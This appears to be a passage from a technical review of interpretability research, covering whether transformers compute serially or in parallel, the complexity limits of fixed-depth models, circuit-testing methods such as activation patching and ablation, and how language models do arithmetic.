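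Song and Ye explain the threshold by how quickly models memorise. They found that a model needs roughly 12 × e^(11.1f) epochs to memorise random answers, where f is the fraction of its capacity that the data fills. A model with twice the necessary capacity needs about 3,100 epochs, and one with ten times the capacity needs about 37. Small models therefore find the general rule before they finish memorising, while large ones memorise first and generalise later. But more data slows memorising, and the fitted formulas predicted that above a modulus of about 168 no model size would consistently memorise first. At moduli of 197 and 199, no size did so in all ten runs.

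Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimate in *How much do language models memorize?* that full-size models can store about 3.6 bits per weight. They report that models memorise until they reach this capacity and then begin to generalise. At that rate, a model with eight billion weights could hold about 29 billion bits. If a trillion tokens of training text contained just one unpredictable bit each, the total would be about 35 times what the model could store.

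So a language model can't memorise everything, but it could memorise a particular task. The sums of all pairs of numbers below 1,000 take about 11 million bits to store, or 0.04 percent of that capacity, so the objection is much stronger for short arithmetic than for language as a whole. Whether a model builds a table of these sums depends on how many of them appear in its training text and how quickly it can learn a rule instead.

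### What the position predicts for large models

If the efficiency account carries over, the amount and variety of data on a task should determine how a model solves it. The model should learn a general circuit for tasks with many different examples, such as short addition, but keep rare facts memorised. Beckmann and Queloz expect compact circuits to exist alongside cruder heuristics in the same model, so finding some heuristics would not refute the position.

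A model with a general circuit should do about as well on new problems as on ones from its training data. Removing part of the circuit should hurt performance on the whole task, not just on a narrow range of inputs. A full-size language model might add numbers using something like the clock algorithm. Further training on a small, narrow dataset might turn a general skill back into memorised answers.

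To answer a question that chains two facts, a model should first find the bridge entity that links them, then use it to look up the second fact. It should also be able to combine facts in new pairs, as long as the first fact is stored in an earlier layer than the second.

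## The case that fixed depth itself forces parallel solutions

The previous two positions are about which solutions training tends to find, while the third is about which solutions a network could implement with any weights. A short program can process a list of any length by repeating a step, but a forward pass has a fixed number of layers. An algorithm whose chain of dependent steps grows with the input therefore won't fit once the input is long enough, even if training would otherwise find it.

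### Circuits of constant depth

Complexity theorists study this limit with circuits made of simple gates that work on bits. *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits*, a 2021 paper, compares a circuit's depth to a program's running time on an idealised, fully parallel computer. A threshold gate takes any number of bits and checks whether at least, or at most, k of them are 1. For example, a gate that checks for at most three ones outputs 0 for 110011, which contains four.

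TC⁰ is the class of problems that threshold circuits can solve with constant depth and a number of gates polynomial in the input length. NC¹ allows only gates with two inputs, but lets depth grow logarithmically with input length. NC¹ contains TC⁰, and most theorists expect it to be larger, but nobody has proved this.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in TC⁰. Attention sums over positions, which threshold gates can do in constant depth, and the MLP processes each position separately. Each layer is therefore equivalent to a constant-depth circuit, and so is any fixed stack of layers. The proof allows the number of bits per value to grow with the logarithm of the input's length, which is enough to write down a position in the text. Earlier proofs that transformers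 are Turing complete relied on infinitely precise numbers.

Real models use 16 or 32 bits for each number, an even tighter limit. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that such transformers fall into AC⁰, a smaller class without threshold gates. Circuits in AC⁰ can't even decide whether a long string has more ones than zeros. Rounding causes the problem. In the standard 16-bit format, for example, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, so a count that goes up by one at a time gets stuck there.

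Merrill and Sabharwal list several tasks that transformers shouldn't be able to do, including solving systems of linear equations, deciding whether a logical formula can be true, and planning a sequence of actions. Each of these limits depends on an unproved conjecture, for example that TC⁰ doesn't contain every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time. Transformers process all tokens of a text at once, which makes training at a huge scale practical. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that this parallelism also causes the limits, so any equally parallel architecture would probably face similar ones.

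TC⁰ still includes adding, multiplying and sorting numbers of any length, so constant depth allows exact algorithms as long as they are parallel.

### Merging steps in a tree

Some tasks look as if they need a loop but don't. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a string one symbol at a time and updates its state after each:

state after step t = δ(state after step t − 1, symbol t)

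Here δ is the automaton's table of rules. The light switch from earlier is an automaton with two states. For a string of T symbols, a transformer with T layers could do one update per layer. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) studied what a transformer with far fewer layers can do, and used the word "shortcut" for any solution whose depth grows more slowly than T.

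One shortcut is a table of every possible string, but for 100 symbols of two kinds it would need about 10³⁰ entries. Another is to cut the string into chunks and have each layer look up the effect of one chunk. Ten layers could then handle 100 symbols, with only 1,024 possible chunks of ten to recognise. Liu and colleagues set this method aside because the width it needs becomes enormous for long strings. At 10,000 symbols, even a network with 100 layers would have to recognise about 10³⁰ patterns per layer. For short strings, however, chunking looks quite practical, and it is close to what one would expect on the heuristics view.

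A better shortcut stores each symbol's effect on every state as a function and merges these functions in pairs. This works because composing functions is associative, so the result doesn't depend on which neighbours are merged first, as long as the functions stay in order.

Suppose someone rearranges five cups eight times. Each move can be written as five digits that give the new place of the cup in place 1, the cup in place 2, and so on. The move 23451 shifts the first four cups one place to the right and moves the last cup to the front. Two successive moves can be merged into one. If 21345 is followed by 23451, the cup in place 1 goes to place 2 and then to place 3, so the merged move starts with a 3. Tracing all five cups this way gives 32451.

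| Stage | Moves, in order |
|---|---|
| Input | 21345, 23451, 12354, 32145, 23451, 12435, 54321, 21345 |
| After round 1 | 32451, 32154, 24351, 54312 |
| After round 2 | 12543, 41325 |
| After round 3 | 41523 |

Merging the eight moves from left to right also gives 41523, but takes seven merges in a row. The tree also uses seven merges, but in only three rounds. With 1,024 moves, merging from left to right takes 1,023 merges in a row, while the tree takes ten rounds.

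The tree uses less depth but more width than following one cup through the moves. If the question is only where that cup ends up, following it takes seven lookups after reading its first new place. The tree takes 35, five for each merge, because it merges whole moves before the cup's position is known.

Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can do this for every automaton with a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of T and a width that doesn't depend on T.

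### Why five objects are special

Many automata need even less depth. One layer is enough for the light switch, because attention can count the flips and the MLP can check whether the count is odd. Rearrangements of three cups take slightly more. Each move is a rotation by zero, one or two places, with or without a swap. An earlier swap reverses the effect of a later rotation, so a network can count the swaps before each move, flip the sign of the rotation if that count is odd, and then add up the rotations. That takes two rounds of counting for any number of moves. Liu and colleagues showed that a large family of automata can be simulated at constant depth, using a theorem from algebra that automata can be broken into counters and memory units, much as integers can be broken into primes. The depth and width can still become very large if the automaton has many states.

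Rearrangements of five objects don't break down this way. The reason comes from a 1986 theorem by the computer scientist David Barrington. Suppose A and B are two rearrangements, and we do A, do B, undo A and undo B. If either is missing, the rest cancels and every object returns to its place. If both are present, the objects can end up in a new order, so the sequence works as a logical AND. More complicated computations require nesting these sequences inside longer ones. With four objects or fewer, everything cancels after at most three levels of nesting, but with five the nesting can continue forever.

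A list of rearrangements of five objects can encode any computation in NC¹. Theorists believe that no constant-depth method can combine such a list into a single rearrangement, because that would make TC⁰ and NC¹ the same class. Combining the rearrangements in a tree, which takes logarithmic depth, is probably the best that a single forward pass can do.

### What training found

These results concern what some choice of weights could do. To test whether training finds such weights, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random strings of 100 symbols. For every automaton, including the rearrangements of five objects, the best network got more than 99 percent of the states right on new strings. Training was unstable, and they report the best of 20 runs. More complex automata needed deeper networks.

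A network with 16 layers can't process 100 symbols at one per layer, so these networks must have merged steps. Combining the symbols pairwise in a tree would take seven rounds. Liu and colleagues don't claim that the networks built such a tree, and chunked lookup could also explain some of the results. The researchers did find attention heads that summed evenly over earlier positions, as counting requires.

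The transformers did much worse on unfamiliar strings. A random string of 100 zeros and ones almost always has between 35 and 65 ones. Transformers that had learned to tell odd from even counts on such strings made more errors when Liu and colleagues changed the share of ones, especially at counts that were rare in training. They also failed on longer strings. Recurrent networks, which update a state symbol by symbol, stayed perfectly accurate in both tests. The transformers had probably learned to count in a general way and then memorised which counts are odd, which puts them somewhere between heuristics and algorithms.

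### Writing the steps out

The limit applies to a single forward pass. Liu and colleagues also got transformers to learn the step-by-step solution by training them to write down intermediate states and attend more to recent tokens. These transformers worked on longer strings as well.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyzes how a model's gain from writing depends on the number of tokens it writes for an input of length n. The gains in the table's lower two rows require a slight change to the standard architecture.

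| Tokens written before the answer | What a fixed-depth transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Perhaps slightly more |
| About n | Includes every finite automaton |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems a computer solves in polynomial time |

The proofs use the written tokens as memory. In the cups example, the model would write down the arrangement after each move, and the next forward pass would read it and apply the next move. Li and colleagues proved more generally that a transformer that writes T tokens can compute anything that a circuit with T gates can.

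They also tested this on modular addition, which is easy to do in parallel, and on three tasks that theorists expect to be serial: composing permutations, squaring a number repeatedly, and evaluating a nested logical formula. On the serial tasks, transformers without written steps needed very many layers or failed altogether, while those with written steps succeeded once they had more than a few layers.

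For some problems, adding layers is more efficient than adding width or written tokens. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* compares the three as ways to run an automaton on longer strings. The number of layers has to grow only with the logarithm of the string's length, while the number of written tokens has to grow faster than that, and the width faster than any fixed power of the length.

### Measuring serial depth

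Membership in TC⁰ is yes or no, so it is a poor way to compare two real models. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah instead proposed measuring opaque serial depth, a model's serial depth between two points that people can read. In an ordinary language model, those points are tokens, so this is the depth of one forward pass, however long the chain of thought. They define it using the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Nobody can find that circuit in practice, so they construct a circuit that computes the function and report its depth as an upper bound.

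Their smallest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. The first hidden layer multiplies by a weight and applies a nonlinear function, which makes two operations in a row. The second multiplies, adds four numbers in two rounds, and applies the function, which makes four. The output layer multiplies and adds in two rounds, which makes three, for a total of nine.

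For Google's Gemma 3 models, they calculate upper bounds on serial depth that range from 4,490 operations for the one-billion-weight model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-weight model. The bound therefore grows only about 2.6 times when the number of weights grows 27 times. Text length has even less effect. The bound for the smallest model is 4,370 + 8 × log₂ T for a text of T tokens, so going from 1,024 tokens to 32,768 adds just 40 operations. In a recurrent network, the depth would grow in proportion to the length. A longer input therefore gives a transformer much more parallel work but almost no extra serial work.

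Sheffield and colleagues at Redwood Research allow a gate to be any function of two 32-bit values, so one gate can multiply two numbers by their weights and add the results. Their bound for the same small Gemma model is 1,954. Of its 26 layers, the 22 that attend only to nearby tokens add 73 each, and the 4 that attend to the whole text add 79 each. The final choice of a token adds 32. Both 1,954 and 4,490 are upper bounds on the model's depth. The new bound is lower partly because the rule for gates is looser, and also because Sheffield and colleagues do some of the model's rescaling steps in parallel with other operations.

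They also count a written token as readable, roughly, only if it got its meaning from training on material that people can understand and developers have not since turned it into a code for something else. A model that feeds its internal activations back into its first layer for 1,000 steps, without writing words, would have 1,000 times the depth of one forward pass.

No openly released model that reasons in ordinary text scores above 17,000 on their measure. Depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights a model uses per token, so using 16 times as many weights roughly doubles it. If spending on training keeps growing fivefold a year, they expect depth to double every three to four years.

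The figure measures how long a chain could be, and much of that length has nothing to do with reasoning. For example, adding up a thousand products takes ten rounds, but those aren't ten steps of reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high figure, partly because it runs a normalisation procedure twice per layer, which adds 12,200 operations across its 61 layers. That procedure works on 16 numbers at a time and has no learned weights, so it can't be reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues regard this as a flaw in their definition.

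### Short inputs

The weak point of the architectural argument is that its theorems are about inputs that grow without limit. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that transformers may solve the hard problems easily when inputs are short. Their results are also mostly about exact solutions, but a model can be useful if it is right most of the time.

*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* gives some idea of the input lengths a fixed-depth transformer can handle. In its construction, 32 layers are enough to run an automaton on strings of up to 107 symbols, and 80 layers are enough for about 440,000, which implies that each doubling of the length takes about four more layers. With 80 layers, a transformer could also decide whether a path connects two points in a network of about two billion points. So the theoretical limits of fixed depth may never matter at the input sizes used in practice.

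Serial programs are also possible on short inputs. Moving the five cups eight times takes at most eight steps, and a model with 32 layers could do them one after another. Subtracting 68 from 226 by the school method involves three columns, with each borrow depending on the one before. The question about the mother of the singer of *Superstition* needs two lookups. Unless each step takes many layers, these tasks need far fewer than the model has. If a model handles them with heuristics, the depth limit probably isn't the reason.

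### Unable to be serial, or not pushed to be

The claim that the architecture forces parallel solutions may mean that a network can't run a serial algorithm, or that nothing in training pushes it to learn one. The theorems support only the first claim, and only for long inputs.

In *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave models short stories about a family and asked how two of the people were related, which required combining a chain of two to ten relationships. The models had to answer in one token. In some larger pretrained models, a plausible answer appeared several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference and did badly throughout. Models generally used more layers to combine the information when the chain was longer.

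Curth and colleagues then trained some models further on this task. The change was clearest when training could alter the models freely, with no attempt to preserve their general language ability. Those models used more layers overall to combine the information and reached plausible answers earlier on easy stories. They had the same number of layers as before, so a lack of layers can't explain why they hadn't already worked this way. More likely, ordinary training had done little to encourage this. The result doesn't show that the retrained models worked serially, however, because a tree of merges also needs more rounds for longer chains.

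The architecture can also discourage serial solutions without ruling them out. A standard transformer has to learn a repeated step separately in each layer that uses it, and the last copies help only with inputs long enough to need them, which may be rare. A parallel solution may then be easier to learn even though the serial one would fit within the model's depth.

These explanations imply different results from changing the architecture. If models run out of layers, adding more should help most on the longest chains and make no difference on short ones. If the obstacle is having to relearn the same step, a looped transformer should do better than an ordinary one of equal depth. If training gives models no reason to work serially, neither change would help much unless the training data also changed.

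## How to test whether a computation is serial or parallel

A correct answer rarely reveals how a model reached it. A model that answers 158 to 226 − 68 could be doing column subtraction or summing contributions from many neurons. To distinguish the two mechanisms, researchers need tests on which they would produce different results. Each of these tests can mislead, usually in a different way from the others.

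### Swapping an intermediate value

Subtracting 68 from 226 column by column produces an intermediate value that doesn't appear in the answer: a borrow from the tens column, needed because 6 is smaller than 8. Subtracting 68 from 229 doesn't require that borrow. A researcher can run a model on 229 − 68, copy the activations that hold the "no borrow" value, and insert them into the run on 226 − 68. If the model does column subtraction, the tens column should now skip the borrow and the answer should be 168, rather than the normal answer, 158, or the answer to the other problem, 161. Heuristics don't compute a borrow, so no swap should reliably produce 168.

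This is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which a proposed algorithm predicts what each swap should do. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, give the theory behind it. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each of its variables corresponds to some part of the network's activations, and changing that part has the same effect as changing the variable. They measure how closely a network fits with

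interchange intervention accuracy = (swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer) / (all swaps tried)

One success is weak evidence, because a vote among heuristics could plausibly also give 168 as a wrong answer close to the correct one. High accuracy over many pairs of problems is much harder to get by luck.

The borrow is probably spread over many neurons, so researchers usually train a map that translates activations into separate variables. They make the swap in those variables and translate back. Most use a linear map, in practice a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without the restriction to linear maps, and under fairly mild assumptions, for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some map will match the two.

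They also tried this on sentences where one of two friends gives something to the other and the model has to supply the recipient's name. With a flexible enough map, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 percent even for language models with random weights, which can't do the task. An untrained network's activations still contain the whole input, so the map itself can presumably compute much of the answer. Linear maps reached near-perfect accuracy only when the model was fully trained.

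Untrained networks are a useful control. Restricting the map to linear functions assumes that networks store variables linearly, but there is evidence that they store some features in other ways. A failed swap could therefore mean that the algorithm is absent or that the map was too simple.

Swaps can also create activations that the network would never produce. Suppose the normal activations of two neurons fill a disc with a radius of 1. One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Taking the first neuron's value from the first input and the second neuron's from the second gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre, outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that for a normal range of almost any shape, enough swaps of this kind will produce activations outside it. They found such shifts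 with three common intervention methods.

A shift in activations does no harm if later layers ignore it. It matters more if it turns on a normally inactive pathway, because that pathway might happen to produce the answer the researcher predicted. Grant and colleagues suggest, as a first step, training the map to keep swapped activations closer to normal ones.

### Checking the order of steps

In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) look for signs that dependent steps finish in order, using tasks such as finding the birth year of a book's author. At every layer, they use the logit lens to rank all tokens, then score the input, the intermediate value and the answer by one divided by their rank. If the computation is serial, the author's score should peak in an earlier layer than the year's. A composed table, which maps the book directly to the year, should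 produce the year with no sign of the author.

Finding the author before the year is weak evidence that the computation is serial, however. The model might recall the author whenever it reads the title but get the year directly from the title. Probes have the same problem, and the logit lens can also miss a value that is there. Khandelwal and Pavlick therefore repeated their analysis with a second decoding method and tested some of the values by intervening on them.

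Averages can hide what happens on individual questions. In tests on a Llama 3 model with three billion weights, the intermediate value's score was either below 0.1 or at least 0.5 on 82 percent of questions, so an average of 0.3 would describe few questions.

The order test is stronger when combined with swaps. If the computation is serial, replacing the author should change the answer only after the first step has written the author's name into the stream and before the second step has read it. If the model uses a composed table instead, there is no such interval.

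Back-patching, reviewed in *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), is another test of timing. The researcher copies the stream from a higher layer, inserts it at a lower layer and runs the model again from there. If this corrects a wrong answer, the first step probably finished too late for the second to use it. A model that looks up the answer in a composed table should gain nothing. But back-patching gives the network extra serial steps, so a corrected answer shows what the model could do with more depth, not what it normally does.

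### Removing one kind of rule

If a model relies on heuristics, removing neurons like the one for results between 150 and 180 should mainly reduce accuracy on subtractions with results in that range. Removing a step of a general algorithm should reduce accuracy on all problems that use the step, whatever the size of the answer.

Selective damage alone does not show that a model uses heuristics. Removing the borrow step from column subtraction would spoil 226 − 68 but not 268 − 26, which needs no borrowing. Researchers also have to check what the failed problems have in common, because a shared step suggests an algorithm and a shared range of answers suggests a heuristic.

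Removing any part of a network tends to make it perform worse, so the experiment also needs controls. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compare removing a task's circuit with removing either a random set of other components, matched in number and type, or the circuits of other tasks. Across five models and six tasks, the result depended on what they counted as a component.

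Removing a task's own circuit of whole attention heads and MLPs lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, or 5.4 points more with a different method of finding circuits. When the circuits consisted of single neurons, the damage was much more specific to the task, but typically only about 4 percent of the neurons in one example's circuit also appeared in the circuits of at least half the examples. The same model can therefore seem to use general mechanisms or narrow rules, depending on the size of the components studied. Removing a component can also do less damage than expected because others compensate for it.

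A researcher must find a rule before removing it, and simple rules are easier to find than complex structures. Even the clock algorithm can look like a heuristic if someone studies only one part of it. For 50 + 80, the network's frequency-14 component gives almost equal scores to 9, 17 and 25, which looks like a crude rule for raising three candidates. Researchers can recognize the general procedure only by checking other sums and seeing how the five frequencies fit together. It therefore helps to test the same search method on a network whose algorithm is already known.

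### Unfamiliar inputs and patterns of error

Algorithms should work better than heuristics on inputs outside the training range, but the way accuracy falls is also informative. If a model does column subtraction but gets each column wrong 2 percent of the time, it will solve about 94 percent of three-column problems, 82 percent of ten-column problems and 67 percent of twenty-column problems. A missing rule should cause a more abrupt drop, with near-perfect accuracy on problems the rules cover and very low accuracy on the rest.

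A faulty procedure and a missing rule also produce different wrong answers. A faulty procedure leaves errors that match a failed step, such as an answer that is exactly 10 too high after a missed borrow. These errors should be scattered, and rewording a question should change which problems fail. A missing rule should produce the same kind of mistake on the same kind of input, however the question is worded. Pan and colleagues describe a study in which models treated operations as if their order didn't matter. The models did well on examples with a fixed template, but their performance collapsed when the researchers shuffled the premises. That looks more like a missing rule than random errors.

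Neither pattern is conclusive. A true algorithm will also fail on long inputs if it runs out of layers. In Llama3-8B, numbers above 1,000 take more than one token, so testing on longer numbers also tests whether the model can combine a number's tokens.

For chained facts, the equivalent test is to leave some combinations out of training and ask about them later. This is fairly easy with a model trained from scratch. With a large pretrained model, nobody can be sure that the book and the author's birth year never appeared together in its training text, so the model may have memorised the answer to a question that seems new.

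### Harder problems and extra capacity

If a model works serially, longer problems should use more of its layers, while heuristics that work side by side should need about the same depth for every length. Curth and colleagues tested whether depth increases with length, using their stories about families. Combining ten relationships one after another takes nine steps, but combining them in a tree takes only four rounds. How depth increases with length is therefore more informative than whether it increases.

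Curth and colleagues used patching to find the layers that do the combining. They changed one relationship in a story, such as "brother" to "father", and ran the changed story. Then they restored the original activations at one layer and one position, and measured how far this moved the prediction back:

recovery = (patched score − changed score) / (original score − changed score)

Each score is the difference between the logits of the original answer and the new one. Restoring the changed word helps only in layers before its information has moved to later positions, while restoring the final position helps only in layers after the information it needs has arrived there. Together, these results show when information moves through the network.

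A close vote among parallel heuristics can look like a longer computation. If a hard question gives the right answer a smaller lead, more layers may have to add their votes before that answer ranks first, even though no vote depends on another. Answers read from middle layers can also differ from the model's final output. In Phi-4-Reasoning, a Microsoft model, the logit lens gave the right answer for up to half of the ten-relationship stories at middle layers, but the final output was right for only 10 percent. Curth and colleagues suspect that an unfamiliar prompt format was part of the reason.

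The results also depend on which tokens researchers average over. Csordás and colleagues measured depth over every token of a written answer, and many of those tokens may need no reasoning. A benchmark question may also be hard because it needs a rare fact rather than more steps.

Another approach is to give the model more width or more sequential lookups and see which helps. Suppose a network answers the three-step questions from the earlier example using a composed table, which needs a million entries. If the network has room for 500,000, it can answer half the questions, and doubling its width lets it answer them all. If it instead stores separate facts but can do only two lookups in a row, doubling its width won't help, but adding a third lookup will.

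Wider layers and meaningless filler tokens before the answer add only parallel capacity, while extra layers, loop passes and written intermediate steps add serial capacity.

These comparisons are usually confounded. Extra layers can also hold more heuristics, written steps also serve as memory, and extra loop passes increase total computation. Filler tokens can also fail because the model never learned to use the extra positions.

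### One question, four tests

Take the question "What is the home town of the captain of the *Marigold*?" and suppose the facts are these:

- Ortega is captain of the *Marigold*, owns the *Tern* and comes from Porto.
- Lindqvist owns the *Petrel*, comes from Bergen and has a mother called Freya.
- Moreau is captain of the *Petrel* and comes from Nantes.

For the swap, the researcher runs the model on "Who is the mother of the owner of the *Petrel*?" and copies activations from that run into the run on the *Marigold* question. If the activations carry the intermediate person, Lindqvist, the model should answer Bergen. If they carry only the ship, it should answer Nantes, the home town of the *Petrel*'s captain. If they carry the finished answer, it should answer Freya. Using a source question about the home town of the *Petrel*'s captain would not distinguish these cases, because the model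 would answer Nantes in all three.

In the removal test, the researcher deletes the stored entry that produces "Porto" and then asks two more questions, one directly about Ortega's home town and one about the home town of the *Tern*'s owner.

The held-out test leaves the *Marigold* question out of training and has two versions. In the easier version, the model trains on other questions that have the *Marigold*'s captain as their first step, and on some that have Ortega's home town as their second step. In the harder version, Ortega's home town appears only in one-step questions.

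The table gives hypothetical readings for ideal versions of each mechanism. They are not results from an experiment.

| Test | Composed table | Two copies in different layers | One table in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the intermediate person | Never Bergen | Bergen, if the swap falls between the two lookups | Bergen, if the swap falls between the two passes |
| Check the order of steps | Porto appears without Ortega | Ortega appears in lower layers, Porto in higher ones | Ortega appears after the first pass, Porto after the second |
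| Delete the entry that produces Porto | Only the *Marigold* question fails | The *Marigold* and *Tern* questions fail, but the direct question can survive | All three questions fail |
| Ask held-out combinations | Fails both versions | Passes the easier version, fails the harder one | Passes both versions |

The first two tests distinguish the composed table from the other mechanisms, but the removal and held-out tests are needed to distinguish two copies from a loop. A real model may well mix the mechanisms, for example by memorising the answers to common questions and looking up the rest in two steps. The swap would then give Bergen for only some questions, and a single overall score would be misleading.

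### How much a circuit explains

Researchers often test a proposed circuit by ablating everything else and measuring what survives. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses this formula:

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything ablated) / (full model's score − score with everything ablated)

A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the whole model. Suppose the full model scores 10 and the circuit scores 8. If the fully ablated model scores 0, faithfulness is 0.8. If the ablation instead uses averages from similar prompts, which still contain some useful information, the fully ablated model might score 5, and faithfulness would drop to 0.6. In practice, changing the ablation would usually change the circuit's score too.

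The choice of replacement values can change the result greatly. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) replaces the values of connections outside a circuit with those from an altered prompt. When it used averages instead, some circuits for a task about docstrings (notes that document a program's functions) scored 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, while one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) addresses this by testing the same attention heads under removal and under patching in both directions.

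Replacing activations with their averages can also push a model outside its normal range and remove variation it needs, as *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) acknowledges. The paper also reports trying a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from inputs that should be equivalent if the explanation is right. Even one of that test's conditions was much harder to satisfy.

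The size of the circuit also matters. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits, notes that the field has no standard measure and proposes averaging faithfulness over many sizes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit did better than all 100. This rules out luck, but a quite different circuit might do just as well.

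### Several circuits for the same behaviour

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed how serious this problem can be. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit, and 85 circuits reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, each of these could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in more than 500 ways. The researchers also took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that responded correctly to every swap. They found 159, with matches for both algorithms.

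Larger networks had more explanations. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, up to about four tasks, so a language model, which has to do many things with the same weights, might be less ambiguous than these toy networks. But nobody can check every circuit in a language model, and Méloux and colleagues still found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Li and Subramani also found disagreement in real language models. When two methods looked for the circuit of the same task, only 23 percent of the components selected by either method were selected by both, while one of those methods gave 56 percent overlap for circuits of different tasks.

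Méloux and colleagues suggest that several valid explanations may be acceptable if each one predicts and helps control the network's behaviour. How much this ambiguity matters for telling serial from parallel computation depends on which explanations remain. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". These algorithms differ, but both take two rounds of gates, so tests that can't distinguish them can still establish that the network needs two dependent steps. If the remaining explanations include both a composed table and a chain of two lookups, we still don't know whether the network works serially.

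## Does a model add numbers by heuristics or by an algorithm?

Arithmetic is the best place to compare the two positions because researchers on both sides have looked inside some of the same models. Nikankin and colleagues studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, and concluded that language models do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and a close relative of Llama3-8B. They concluded that the models add with a version of the clock algorithm, the method of adding angles that Nanda and colleagues found in a toy network.

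### The rules behind 226 − 68

Llama3-8B starts working on "226 − 68 =" in the first layer, where MLP neurons add facts about each number to its vector. Nikankin and colleagues found one neuron that responds to numbers above 100, such as 226, and another that responds to numbers ending in 8, such as 68. Attention heads then copy this information to the equals sign.

From layer 16 onward, the MLP neurons at that last position do most of the computation. Some respond to only one of the two numbers, for example when the first number is even. Their outputs often don't favour any sensible answer and seem to be used by later neurons instead, so the bag of heuristics has some order. Other neurons respond to both numbers and raise the scores of possible answers, like the neuron for results between 150 and 180. A neuron in layer 29 responds when the result is a multiple of eight, so it should activate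 for 226 − 66 = 160 but not for 226 − 68 = 158.

Nikankin and colleagues patched neurons one at a time and found that about 200 per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough to keep the circuit working. Over 16 layers, that is about 3,200 neurons for each of the four operations. The sets for two operations overlapped by 54 percent on average.

They then listed the types of rule they had seen. A rule could cover a range of values, a remainder after division, a pattern of digits or two equal numbers. For division, it could also cover a small set of unrelated results. They counted a neuron as following a rule if the rule covered at least 60 percent of the prompts the neuron responded to or helped most. By this standard, 91 percent of the 3,200 neurons followed at least one rule.

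This threshold is much easier to pass for some rules than for others. Half of all prompts have an even first number, so a neuron unrelated to evenness would overlap with that rule by about 50 percent by chance. For multiples of eight, the chance overlap would be about 12 percent. There are also many rules to choose from, since remainders alone give 249 combinations. The removal experiments are therefore better evidence than the 91 percent figure.

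In the first experiment, the researchers switched off all the neurons that followed a given rule. Accuracy on problems the rule covers fell by an average of 29 points from 95 percent, and it generally fell less on other problems. In the second, they switched off neurons for one problem at a time, choosing them from the rules that cover that problem. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 such neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen heuristic neurons reduced it much less.

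Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons' combined push towards the right answer was slightly weaker. This does not fit the simplest version of the heuristics view, in which a model fails on problems that too few rules cover.

The rules also seem to accumulate gradually. Pythia's developers published checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, and the earliest with good arithmetic is from step 23,000 of 143,000. At every checkpoint from that one on, the neurons that would remain in the final set accounted for most of the rules' contribution, 79 percent on average. Nikankin and colleagues found no sign of a different mechanism that the rules later replaced, and no sudden switch like the one in grokking.

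### Waves underneath the rules

Many of these rules repeat at regular intervals. A neuron for even results responds to every second number, and a neuron for results ending in 8 responds to every tenth. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) describe such patterns as waves. They gave GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model with 48 layers, further training on sums of numbers up to 260, until it answered 99.7 percent of new problems correctly. They then broke each layer's effect on the model's scores for possible answers into waves of different lengths, which they call Fourier features.

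For 15 + 93, adding up just five waves was enough to pick out 108. The long waves give the approximate size of the answer, and the short ones, with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, distinguish it from its neighbours. Zhou and colleagues could remove the two kinds separately:

- Without the long waves in the MLP outputs, accuracy fell to 36 percent. The last digit was usually right, but the answers were off by 10, 50 or 100.
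- Without the short waves in the attention outputs, accuracy fell to 78 percent, and the wrong answers were less than 6 away from the right one.

Removing the low-frequency components from attention or the high-frequency components from the MLPs made almost no difference. Attention and MLPs may divide the work differently in other models. In Llama3-8B the important attention heads mostly copy information, and in GPT-J the MLPs do most of the calculating.

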